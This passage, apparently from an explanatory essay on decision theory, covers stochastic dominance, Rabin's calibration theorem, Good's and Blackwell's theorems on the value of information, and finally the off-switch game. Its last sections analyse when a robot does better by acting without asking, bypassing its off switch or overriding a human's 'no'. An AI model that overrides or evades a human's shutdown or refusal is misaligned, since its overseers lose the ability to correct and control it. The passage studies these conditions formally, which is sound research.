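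| Sure 4, against even chance of 0 or 10 | unranked | unranked | unranked | gamble |

The more we assume about an agent, the more pairs we can compare, but the more ways we can be wrong about the agent. Someone who must repay a $10 debt tonight, and for whom $5 is no better than nothing, prefers more money to less. The conclusion in the first row applies to this person, but the one in the second row doesn't, because the second $5 is worth more to them than the first.

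Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that only concave functions agree with every ranking in their sense of "riskier", so adding any other function to the class would lose at least one of those rankings. If two lotteries with the same average are unranked, two risk-averse agents can disagree about which to choose.

### Leaving out extreme utility functions

Almost everybody would prefer a lottery with a 1% chance of 1 and a 99% chance of a million to getting 2 for certain, but the lottery does not dominate the sure 2 in either sense. This is because an agent with the utility function min(x, 2) would prefer the sure amount, which is worth 2 to it, while the lottery is worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99. Replacing the million with a billion would not change this, because the agent gets no extra utility from anything above 2.

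Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, discuss a very similar example and propose to leave such functions out. Let M be the most that an extra dollar is worth anywhere in the range of outcomes, and m the least. For a chosen number ε between 0 and 1/2, their class contains the increasing functions with

M ≤ m × (1/ε − 1)

The agent in such a class who likes the lottery least values the second dollar at M and each later dollar at only m. By choosing the lottery over the sure 2, this agent loses 0.01 × M in expected utility and gains 0.99 × 999,998 × m. The lottery is therefore at least as good as the sure 2 if M is no more than about 99 million times m.

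Leshno and Levy's general rule, *almost stochastic dominance*, uses only the probabilities. It measures the gap between the two options' chances of yielding more than x, for each amount x, and adds up the gaps over all x. One option almost dominates the other if the gaps where the other has the higher chance make up no more than a share ε of the total. Leshno and Levy proved that this condition holds exactly when every utility function in the class gives the first option at least as high an expected utility. In the example, the gaps against the lottery add up to 0.01, out of a total of about 990,000.

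So ε sets the trade-off in the table. As ε falls towards 0, the class grows, and an option that almost dominates another for every ε also dominates it in the ordinary sense. As ε rises towards 1/2, M and m must become nearly equal, and the rule reduces to choosing the option with the higher average.

Leshno and Levy prove a theorem about every utility function in a smaller class, and then judge that most people's utility functions belong to it. The word "most" in the title refers to that judgment, since they don't count utility functions or weight them. They accept that the choice of ε is subjective, and suggest setting it by experiment, raising the top prize until, say, 95% of subjects choose the risky option.

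The exclusion therefore rests on an empirical assumption about what people want, and that assumption can fail for ordinary people in unusual circumstances. Suppose someone will die tonight without a medicine that costs 2. The sure amount buys it, while the lottery carries a 1% risk of death, and refusing that risk for a million is not pathological. The bound also excludes many agents who would make the same choice as everyone else. For an agent with the utility function −1/x, the first of these dollars is worth a million million times as much as the last, which puts the agent far outside the class. But the sure 2 has a utility of −0.5 and the lottery has an expected utility of about −0.01, so this agent would take the lottery too.

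Leshno and Levy apply their rule to the dispute over whether people who invest for longer should hold more stocks. In their example, stocks return 5% or 12% a year and bonds 7% or 9%. Stocks never dominate bonds, because the worst possible result is always worse with stocks, but the share of the gaps against stocks shrinks towards zero as the years go by. Leshno and Levy conclude that most long-term investors should prefer stocks. They concede an exception, due to the economist Paul Samuelson. If an investor's utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root, the utility of several years' growth is the product of the utilities of each year's growth. When the years are independent, expected utilities multiply in the same way, so an investor of this kind who prefers bonds for one year prefers them for any number of years. Leshno and Levy exclude this investor from "most" by calling the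 utility function extreme, but admit that this is "rather subjective".

Leshno and Levy's version for risk-averse agents had a more serious problem. It limits how unevenly the value of an extra dollar may decline, and *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample to the theorem. One lottery yields 2 dollars with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise; the other yields 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. The first lottery ranks higher under Leshno and Levy's condition with ε = 1/5. But the class includes a function that, up to a constant, assigns 1, 2, 3 and 5 dollars the utilities 0, 9, 16.625 and 22.125, which gives the first lottery an expected utility of about 12.28 and the second about 12.47.

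Leshno and Levy compared probabilities for risk-averse agents when they needed to compare average shortfalls. Tzeng and colleagues proved a corrected version that compares average shortfalls, and they confirm that the theorem for increasing functions is sound. *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance* argues that the original rule takes too much computation for searching through many possible portfolios, and offers a variant that reduces the search to a linear programming problem.

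### From one refused bet to a whole class

Stochastic dominance results start from a class of utility functions and identify choices that are the same under all of them. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin started from a choice instead, and asked what else it implies for every concave utility function consistent with it.

Rabin's *calibration theorem* concerns an agent that maximises the expected utility of its final wealth, with an increasing concave utility function. Suppose this agent would turn down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at every wealth level. Then it must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. That second refusal is absurd, even though the first seems reasonable.

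Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give an accessible proof for losses of 1,680 or more. We can get below 1,000 by a similar argument that goes up and down in steps of 110. Turning down the small bet at wealth x means that

u(x + 110) − u(x) ≤ u(x) − u(x − 100)

Since u is concave, the 100 dollars just below x are worth at most 100/110 as much as the 110 dollars just below x. Therefore

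u(x + 110) − u(x) ≤ (10/11) × [u(x) − u(x − 110)]

In other words, every step of 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it. Let A be the value of the step just below the agent's present wealth. The steps above are worth at most (10/11)A, (10/11)²A and so on, and however many there are, they add up to less than 10A. The steps below are worth at least A, 1.1A, 1.21A and so on, and the first eight add up to more than 11.4A. A loss of 880 therefore lowers the agent's utility by more than any gain could raise it, and a loss of 1,000 lowers it further.

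The proof applies the refusal again at each new step, so it requires the agent to refuse the small bet at every wealth level. A single refusal implies very little. Suppose each dollar below an agent's present wealth is worth 1.2 units of utility and each dollar above it is worth 1. The agent turns down the small bet, because it would lose 120 or gain 110 in utility, but it would risk 1,000 dollars to gain 1,300. Standard utility functions don't produce the refusal at every wealth level. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, an agent with wealth w prefers the small bet when (w + 110)(w − 100) is greater than w², which is true whenever w is above 1,100.

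Nobody can observe a person's choices at every wealth level, so applying the theorem requires extrapolation, but only over a limited range of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reproduce one of Rabin's calculations for an agent that turns down the small bet at any wealth up to 300,000. At a wealth of 290,000, this agent would also turn down an even chance of losing 20,000 or gaining 160 billion.

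Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that people who decline favourable small bets violate expected utility theory. They thought a better theory should include *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Cox and Sadiraj reply that the argument only counts against one way of describing the outcomes. The axioms of expected utility theory don't specify whether outcomes are levels of final wealth or changes in wealth. If they are changes, the agent faces the same decision however rich it is, so turning down the small bet at every wealth level imposes only one inequality on the utility function instead of infinitely many. In their example, a gain of y dollars has a utility of y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and each dollar lost lowers utility by 0.9. This agent always turns down the small bet, but it accepts an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or gaining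 3,412.

Under this reply, two people who end up with the same wealth may be in different outcomes, because one got there by a gain and the other by a loss. One could object that this gives Rabin most of what he wanted, since it makes the agent care about changes from a reference point. Cox and Sadiraj also acknowledge that such an agent would invest the same amount in a risky asset whether it was rich or poor, which they find implausible. They therefore propose a utility function that depends separately on initial wealth and on the change in wealth. The theorem does not apply to this model either, because the model does not simply add the two together.

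*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also work against quite general alternatives to expected utility. Cox and Sadiraj reach a similar conclusion from a different pattern of refusing small gambles. Every possible payoff in these gambles is a gain, so loss aversion can't explain the refusals.

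## Is free information valuable under every utility function?

Stochastic dominance can't guide a choice until we assume something about what the agent wants. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, without any such assumption, that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds the idea earlier, in Savage's work of 1954 and in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

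### Choosing after a forecast

The first walker values staying dry with nothing to carry at 10, carrying the umbrella at 5 and getting wet at 0. The chance of rain is still 0.6, but now the walker can check a forecast before choosing. The forecast is right with probability 0.8 whether or not it rains. It therefore predicts rain with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and a dry day with probability 0.44.

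| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this forecast | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Chance of a dry day, given the forecast | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 1.43 | 7.27 |

The walker should take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leave it if the forecast is for a dry day. The expected utility is then 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 6, which is 1 more than the 5 the walker could expect without the forecast.

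The general proof takes one line. Let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of act A once the agent has observed e. Today's expected utility of A is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the observations. An agent who chooses now has to pick one act for all of them, while an agent who looks first can pick the best act for each:

Σ P(e) × max EU(A | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(A | e)

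Here each sum runs over the observations and each maximum over the acts. The inequality holds because the best act after observing e is at least as good, given e, as the act that is best overall. The two sides are equal only if one act is best after every observation the agent might make. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. If it can choose the best tax regime for each of the fifty states, the total will be at least as high as under any one regime for the whole country.

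The proof works for any utilities and any kind of observation, including seeing what a better-informed person decides to do. But the theorem is only about expected utility. The forecast is wrong one day in five, so a walker who trusts it will sometimes get wet.

We can also think of the forecast as adding contingency plans to the walker's two original options. The walker can now always take the umbrella (worth 5), always leave it (4), follow the forecast (6), or do the opposite (3). The first two plans were available without the forecast, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of those two.

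### What the proof takes for granted

Good's theorem requires the observation to be free, and Ahmed and Salow point out that this excludes anything the agent regards as a cost, including time and lost opportunities. Some costs are easy to miss. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. This person would rather choose without finding out, because they prefer the novel for its suspense.

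The example of the novel also shows that "every utility function" needs a restriction here. If the outcomes include whether the agent looked, then whether to look is a grand-world decision, and by Gallow's Proposition 2 not looking is better under infinitely many utility functions. Good's theorem therefore covers every utility function that doesn't depend on whether the agent looked, such as one that assigns the same number to getting wet whether or not the walker checked the forecast.

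The observation also must not change the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The test uses up the match before they need it.

The agent must also expect to update by *conditioning*, which means replacing each of its probabilities with the probability given what it has learned, and then to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines two agents who have no reason to want more information. One is a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

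Graves relaxes the condition about updating in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, which extends Good's result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms goes further and argues that the result holds for any learning experience, as long as the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. The walker example shows why. If we plot the value of the walker's best act against the chance of a dry day, the graph is flat at 5 until the chance reaches one half, then rises in a straight line to 10. On any graph that only bends upwards, as this one does, spreading the probability out around its average cannot lower the average value.

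Good's proof also assumes that the possible observations exclude one another, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance is accurate only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and if it is at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two observations don't exclude one another, because both are true when the hand is at 52 or 53.

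Now suppose the agent can buy two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other if it is at an even number. Before looking, the agent thinks odd and even equally likely and declines both. If it looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads the agent to buy the losing bet. The agent can work this out beforehand, so it should prefer not to look.

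The example assumes that the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is, since an agent who knew that its evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand was at 53. Many people will find this assumption hard to accept. Ahmed and Salow leave the question open and argue only that if Good's theorem depends on a disputed view of perception, it is not the platitude it seems to be. They also consider the reply that a glance would make the middle position much more likely than its neighbours. If each neighbour still has a probability above one quarter, there is a price for the bets at which the agent loses by looking.

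### When is one source better than another?

Suppose the walker can choose between the 80% forecast and one that is right only 60% of the time. The second walker, for whom the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, has the same choice. The table gives each walker's expected utility from making the best use of each:

| | No forecast | 60% forecast | 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 5 | 5 | 6 |
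| Second walker | 4.4 | 4.48 | 5.04 |

The 60% forecast is worth nothing to the first walker. Even when it predicts a dry day, the chance of a dry day is only a half, which is too low to make leaving the umbrella behind the better choice.

Both walkers prefer the 80% forecast, and so would everybody else. This is because anyone who has it can turn it into the 60% forecast by rolling a die and reversing the forecast on a 1 or a 2. The following matrix gives the probabilities:

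| | Pass on "rain" | Pass on "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast is "rain" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Original forecast is "dry" | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The resulting forecast is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. So an agent with the 80% forecast and a die can match any plan that uses the 60% forecast, taking each act with the same probability in each kind of weather. A plan that uses a die is an average of plans that don't, and at least one of those is at least as good as the average.

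Statisticians call a source of this kind an *experiment*. For each state of the world, it specifies the probability of each possible result. The same argument shows that if adding noise to one experiment can produce another, the first is at least as valuable as the second to every agent in every decision problem. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every agent in every decision problem, adding noise to the first can produce the second.

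To see why the converse is true, suppose that no amount of noise turns experiment E into experiment F, and that the agent has one act for each result of F. If the agent observes F and always performs the matching act, it performs each act with a certain probability in each state. These probabilities form a table. Any mixture of the tables achievable with E is also achievable with E, but F's table is not. A flat surface therefore separates F's table from all of E's, and the slope of this surface gives a utility function under which F is worth more than E.

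Blackwell proved the converse for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and in general in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), which credits Sherman and Stein with the case where the experiments have finitely many results. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* proves a stronger version, in which the agent's initial probabilities and available acts are fixed and only the utility function varies. So whenever Blackwell's criterion ranks neither of two experiments above the other, there are two agents who differ only in their utility functions and disagree about which experiment is more valuable.

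For example, the two walkers might see a pessimistic forecast, which predicts rain on every rainy day and on half of the dry days, or an optimistic forecast, which predicts dry weather on every dry day and on half of the rainy days.

| | Pessimistic forecast | Optimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First walker | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second walker | 4.8 | 5 |

The walkers face the same weather and choose between the same two acts, but they prefer different forecasts. The first walker leaves the umbrella only if a dry day is more likely than not, and gains most from a forecast that is always right when it predicts a dry day. The second walker needs only a one-third chance of a dry day and would leave the umbrella even without a forecast, so a reliable warning of rain is more useful to this walker.

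Blackwell gives a simple test for experiments with two states and two results. It starts from even odds and finds the probability of rain after each result. One experiment ranks above another if the interval between its two probabilities contains the other's interval. The 80% forecast gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the 60% forecast gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the 80% forecast ranks higher. The pessimistic forecast gives 0 and 2/3, and the optimistic one gives 1/3 and 1. Neither interval contains the other, so neither forecast ranks above the other.

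With two states and any number of results, one experiment is more informative than another if it spreads these probabilities more widely around the same average. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that one can check this with the test for second-order stochastic dominance. Risk-averse agents dislike this kind of spread in amounts of money, but they benefit from it in their future beliefs, because it comes from learning more.

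Blackwell also applied the ranking to the design of surveys. Suppose an investigator knows how common two traits are, and wants to find out whether they occur independently or together at some other specified rate. The investigator can sample from people who have the first trait, people who lack it, people who have the second, or people who lack the second. Blackwell showed that sampling only from the rarest of these four groups is the most informative method, whatever decision depends on the answer.

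How much a source adds to the information an agent already has depends more on the decision. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call two signals substitutes if each is worth less once the agent has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For someone trying to predict rain, a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are usually substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close together. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes in every decision problem, and found that the answer is largely no.

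### Ranking more sources by considering fewer decisions

With three or more states, Blackwell's ranking can be surprisingly strict. The following example adds a medical story to one of his. An illness may be mild, moderate or severe, and a doctor can order one of two tests:

| Chance of a positive result | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp test | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blunt test | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

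The sharp test does not rank above the blunt test, even though the blunt test is nearly useless. Adding noise to the sharp test always leaves the chance of a positive result in a moderate case halfway between the chances in the other two cases. For the blunt test, halfway would be 0.505, which is not its chance in a moderate case, so adding noise to the sharp test cannot reproduce the blunt test.

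By Blackwell's theorem, some agent must therefore prefer the blunt test. Suppose half of all cases are moderate, a quarter are mild and a quarter are severe. One such agent is a doctor recruiting for a trial that needs moderate cases, where enrolling any other patient does as much harm as enrolling a moderate one does good. The sharp test is positive for half of the moderate cases and half of the others, so it doesn't help the doctor choose. The blunt test is positive slightly less often for moderate cases than for the others, so it gives the doctor weak evidence about whom to enroll.

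Most medical decisions are not like this one. Suppose the doctor is choosing how strongly to treat the patient, and if a stronger treatment is better than a weaker one at some level of severity, it is also better at every higher level. Economists call such problems *monotone*. A doctor who uses the blunt test to choose between two treatments gives the stronger one to 49% of mild cases, 50% of moderate ones and 52% of severe ones. With the sharp test, the figures are 0%, 50% and 100%. If the stronger treatment is worse for mild cases and better for severe ones, the sharp test does better, whatever the size of the benefits. If one treatment is best for everybody, the doctor doesn't need either test. The sharp test is therefore at least as good in every monotone problem.

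In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann introduced a general ranking for monotone problems that can compare many experiments Blackwell's ranking cannot. *The value of information in monotone decision problems* (Athey and Levin, 2018) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for all agents with utility functions in various classes to prefer one source of information to another. The recruiting doctor's problem is not monotone, even though its states have an obvious order.

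### Paying to avoid an observation

In Gallow's problem *Pay for Ignorance*, an agent that wants only paperclips gives up many of them to avoid learning a prediction about itself. At the first stage it can give up 90 paperclips or none, and at the second stage it can give up 1 or none. The day before, a predictor that is never wrong studied the agent's program. If it foresaw that the agent would give up 1 paperclip at the second stage, it awarded the agent 100 in advance. The predictor reveals its prediction before the second stage unless the agent gives up the 90. The agent knows all of this.

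| | Predicted to give up 1 | Predicted to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 90, then 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Give up 90, then keep the 1 | 10 | −90 |
| Give up nothing, then 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Give up nothing at either stage | 100 | 0 |

Gallow assumes that the agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, it gives up the single paperclip, because doing so is excellent evidence that it has already received 100. But if it knows the prediction, it already knows whether it received the 100, so it does better by keeping the paperclip.

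At the first stage, the agent can foresee all this. If it learns the prediction, it will keep the paperclip, which the predictor will have foreseen, and end up with nothing. If it gives up 90 to stay ignorant, it will then give up 1 more and end up with 9, so it gives up the 90.

Good's proof fails here because it assumes each observation has the same probability whether or not the agent looks, while in this case the agent's choice about looking is evidence about what it would see. If a fair coin had decided the award, the agent would keep the single paperclip with or without the information, expect 50 paperclips either way, and have no reason to give up the 90. Any agent that always prefers more paperclips and follows the same reasoning would give up the 90, so the shape of the utility function doesn't explain the failure.

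The example also depends on how the agent plans ahead. The reasoning above uses *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes that as given. An agent that uses *resolute choice* picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility. It would give up nothing at the first stage and 1 paperclip at the second, ending up with 99. Gallow notes that a sophisticated agent that could bind its future self would do the same.

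*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it causes, ignoring what the act is merely evidence for. An agent that follows it would keep the single paperclip whether or not it knew the prediction, so it wouldn't pay for ignorance. Skyrms argued that one can repair Good's proof for causal theories, but Schwarz doubts it and gives a case in which a causal decision theorist avoids looking out of a window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that the agent would look, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that it wouldn't. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. The agent can take only one box, and it thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If it looks, it will also learn that it has looked, become confident that the predictor foresaw this,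 and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its present estimate.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

The agents so far have all maximised expected utility in one sense or another. Ahmed and Salow show that giving this up can also make free information unwelcome, using choices made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

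| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function gives both preferences. Gamble 3 is gamble 1 with the prize for tickets 12 to 100 raised from nothing to a million, and gamble 4 is gamble 2 with the same change. The change adds the same expected utility to both gambles, so anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 must also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. Most people's preferences therefore violate the *independence axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries.

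Suppose someone with these preferences can find out before choosing whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the choice makes no difference. If it isn't, gambles 1 and 3 become identical, and so do gambles 2 and 4. The person must then treat the two choices alike, so in at least one of them they will be willing to take the option they reject without the information. In that choice, they should prefer not to find out.

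The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, that permits these preferences. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 4 is worth 1, and gamble 3 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers gamble 4. But if it first learns that the ticket is 11 or lower, it prefers a 10/11 chance of five million, worth about 1.65, to the sure million. The two gambles pay the same on every other ticket, so finding out first amounts to taking gamble 3. Before it learns anything, the agent therefore values choosing without the information at 1 and choosing with it at 0.9901.

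One reply is that such an agent can be exploited, since a bookmaker could charge it a dollar to withhold the information. Some defenders of the theory answer that no such bookmakers exist. Others argue that the agent isn't wasting its dollar, because gamble 4 was never available for free to someone who would switch to gamble 3 on learning more. An agent capable of resolute choice could also take the information and stick with gamble 4.

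One might also object that refusing free evidence is obviously irrational, which counts against any theory that allows it. Buchak responds that inconclusive evidence can mislead. Expected utility theory implies that the likely benefits always outweigh this risk, but that is part of what the two sides dispute. Buchak also suggests that avoiding evidence may be a failure of inquiry even when it is sensible in practice. Ahmed and Salow leave open whether rationality requires independence, and claim only that independence is too contestable for Good's theorem to count as a platitude.

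They propose a weaker principle instead, that if an agent can freely make its act depend on the true answer to a question, it should. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to choose a gamble according to whether the ticket is above 11. One of the available programs picks gamble 4 in either case, so the agent with Allais's preferences loses nothing by using the computer. The argument works for any agent that ranks complete plans by some numerical measure, whether or not that measure is expected utility, because making the act depend on the answer only adds to the plans the agent can choose from.

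## Does a result for every utility function in one scenario hold in other scenarios?

Good's theorem about free information covers a wide range of both decision problems and utility functions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a universal theorem for a single decision problem, in which a robot can stop a human from switching it off.

### The off-switch game

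The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot could perform an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

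The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility. The human knows and follows her own preferences, so she allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 2 or −1. Acting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is 2 and blocks it when U is −1, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

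Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot believes about U. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and switching off yields 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good for each possible value of U, so it is also at least as good on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns.

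The theorem is thus the stronger kind of claim, that one option is best under every utility function the human might have. The robot can leave the last choice to the human, who knows their own preferences, whereas the friend had to choose among the three prizes for someone else.

"Every utility function" here refers to the human's utility function. The theorem doesn't cover robots with other goals. A robot that cared only about performing the action, and valued that at 1, would get 1 by acting and expect only 0.5 from deferring.

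The human's choice also has to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot switched off, deferring would be a mixture of the other two options, so it couldn't be better than both. In the example, deferring would be worth 0.25.

### When the answer can be wrong

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 2 + 0.5 × e × (−1) = 1 − 1.5e

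This is more than the 0.5 from acting only if *e* is below one third.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for any belief about U and any error rates, which may differ between good and bad actions. (The last term of the printed theorem has the probability of a correct choice, but it should have the probability of a mistake, as in the proof.) The formula implies that deferring beats acting when the expected harm the human rightly prevents is greater than the expected good she wrongly prevents. In the example, these are 0.5 × (1 − e) and e. Mistakenly allowing a bad action doesn't count against deferring, because a robot that didn't defer would have taken that action anyway.

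How many mistakes the robot should tolerate depends on how confident it is:

| Probability that U is 2 rather than −1 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 1.5e | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 − 1.9e | 1/19 |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 − 1.99e | 1/199 |

For any nonzero *e*, however small, a sufficiently confident robot should act without asking. So after a small change to the scenario, the theorem no longer holds for every belief the robot could have.

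Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were aware of this. They remark that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch. They also work out a case in which the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's gain from deferring is then

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

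The slope measures how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with U. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and her choices closely match her interests. A designer could encourage deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but in the paper's simulations this made the robot less useful to the human.

A human may be better off with a less deferential robot. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better for her than one that follows her literal orders.

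Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, keeps the human rational but removes the assumption that the robot has perfect access to her preferences. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in between equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Rob could be sure of her answer. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth

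0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is better once ε is above about 1.2%. The calculation is the same as for human error, but it applies even if Alice is never wrong about what she wants.

Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem in this example, so it should still welcome free information. The theorem doesn't imply that Rob should defer, because deferring also prevents it from booking after Alice says no. When ε is 2%, a "no" leaves about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking gains 45 on average if she would like it and loses only 5 on average if she wouldn't, so Rob would book despite her answer. Listening and then choosing is therefore worth 40, the same as booking outright, while deferring is worth about 39.7.

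One could reply that Rob is right to book because a "no" from Alice is fairly likely to be misleading, and Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard.

Neth also questions whether a robot would maximise expected utility and whether it would be certain that it will update by conditioning. An agent that doesn't meet both conditions can end up avoiding free information. The objection about expected utility has less force in the original game, where deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so even a robot with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences has no reason to avoid it. But a robot that might update wrongly may do better not to ask if it keeps the final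 choice after hearing the answer.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and a robot has obtained some code for the job. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

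| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always defers. A human with version 1.0 can't tell whether the code would gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she would gain 2 on average, so she agrees. She has version 2.0 half the time, so always deferring is worth 1 on average.

They can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human then knows that any code the robot asks about is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always deferring is no longer optimal, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

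It would be natural to try to restore deference by telling the human more, but this can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the robot always to defer. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, always deferring gives an average payoff of 7/6. But the robot can now do better by running type A code without asking and deferring only about type B, which she will refuse only on version 1.0. This avoids the loss of 5 and raises the average payoff to 4/3. So when the human has more information, the best average payoff is higher, but the robot defers to her less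 often.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the robot's observations contain no information about the situation beyond what the human's observations contain, the robot always defers in at least one optimal arrangement. This holds even if the human doesn't know everything about the situation. The original theorem depends on the same condition, so this result extends it to many other games.

The same condition is met if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, so always deferring is optimal again. In the file example, the human would then run only compatible code, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the robot can send only some of the information, always deferring is not guaranteed to be optimal, and letting it send slightly more can make it defer less often. All these results assume that the human is rational, that asking her does not reduce the payoff, and that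 the game lasts one round.

### When the robot has the wrong goal

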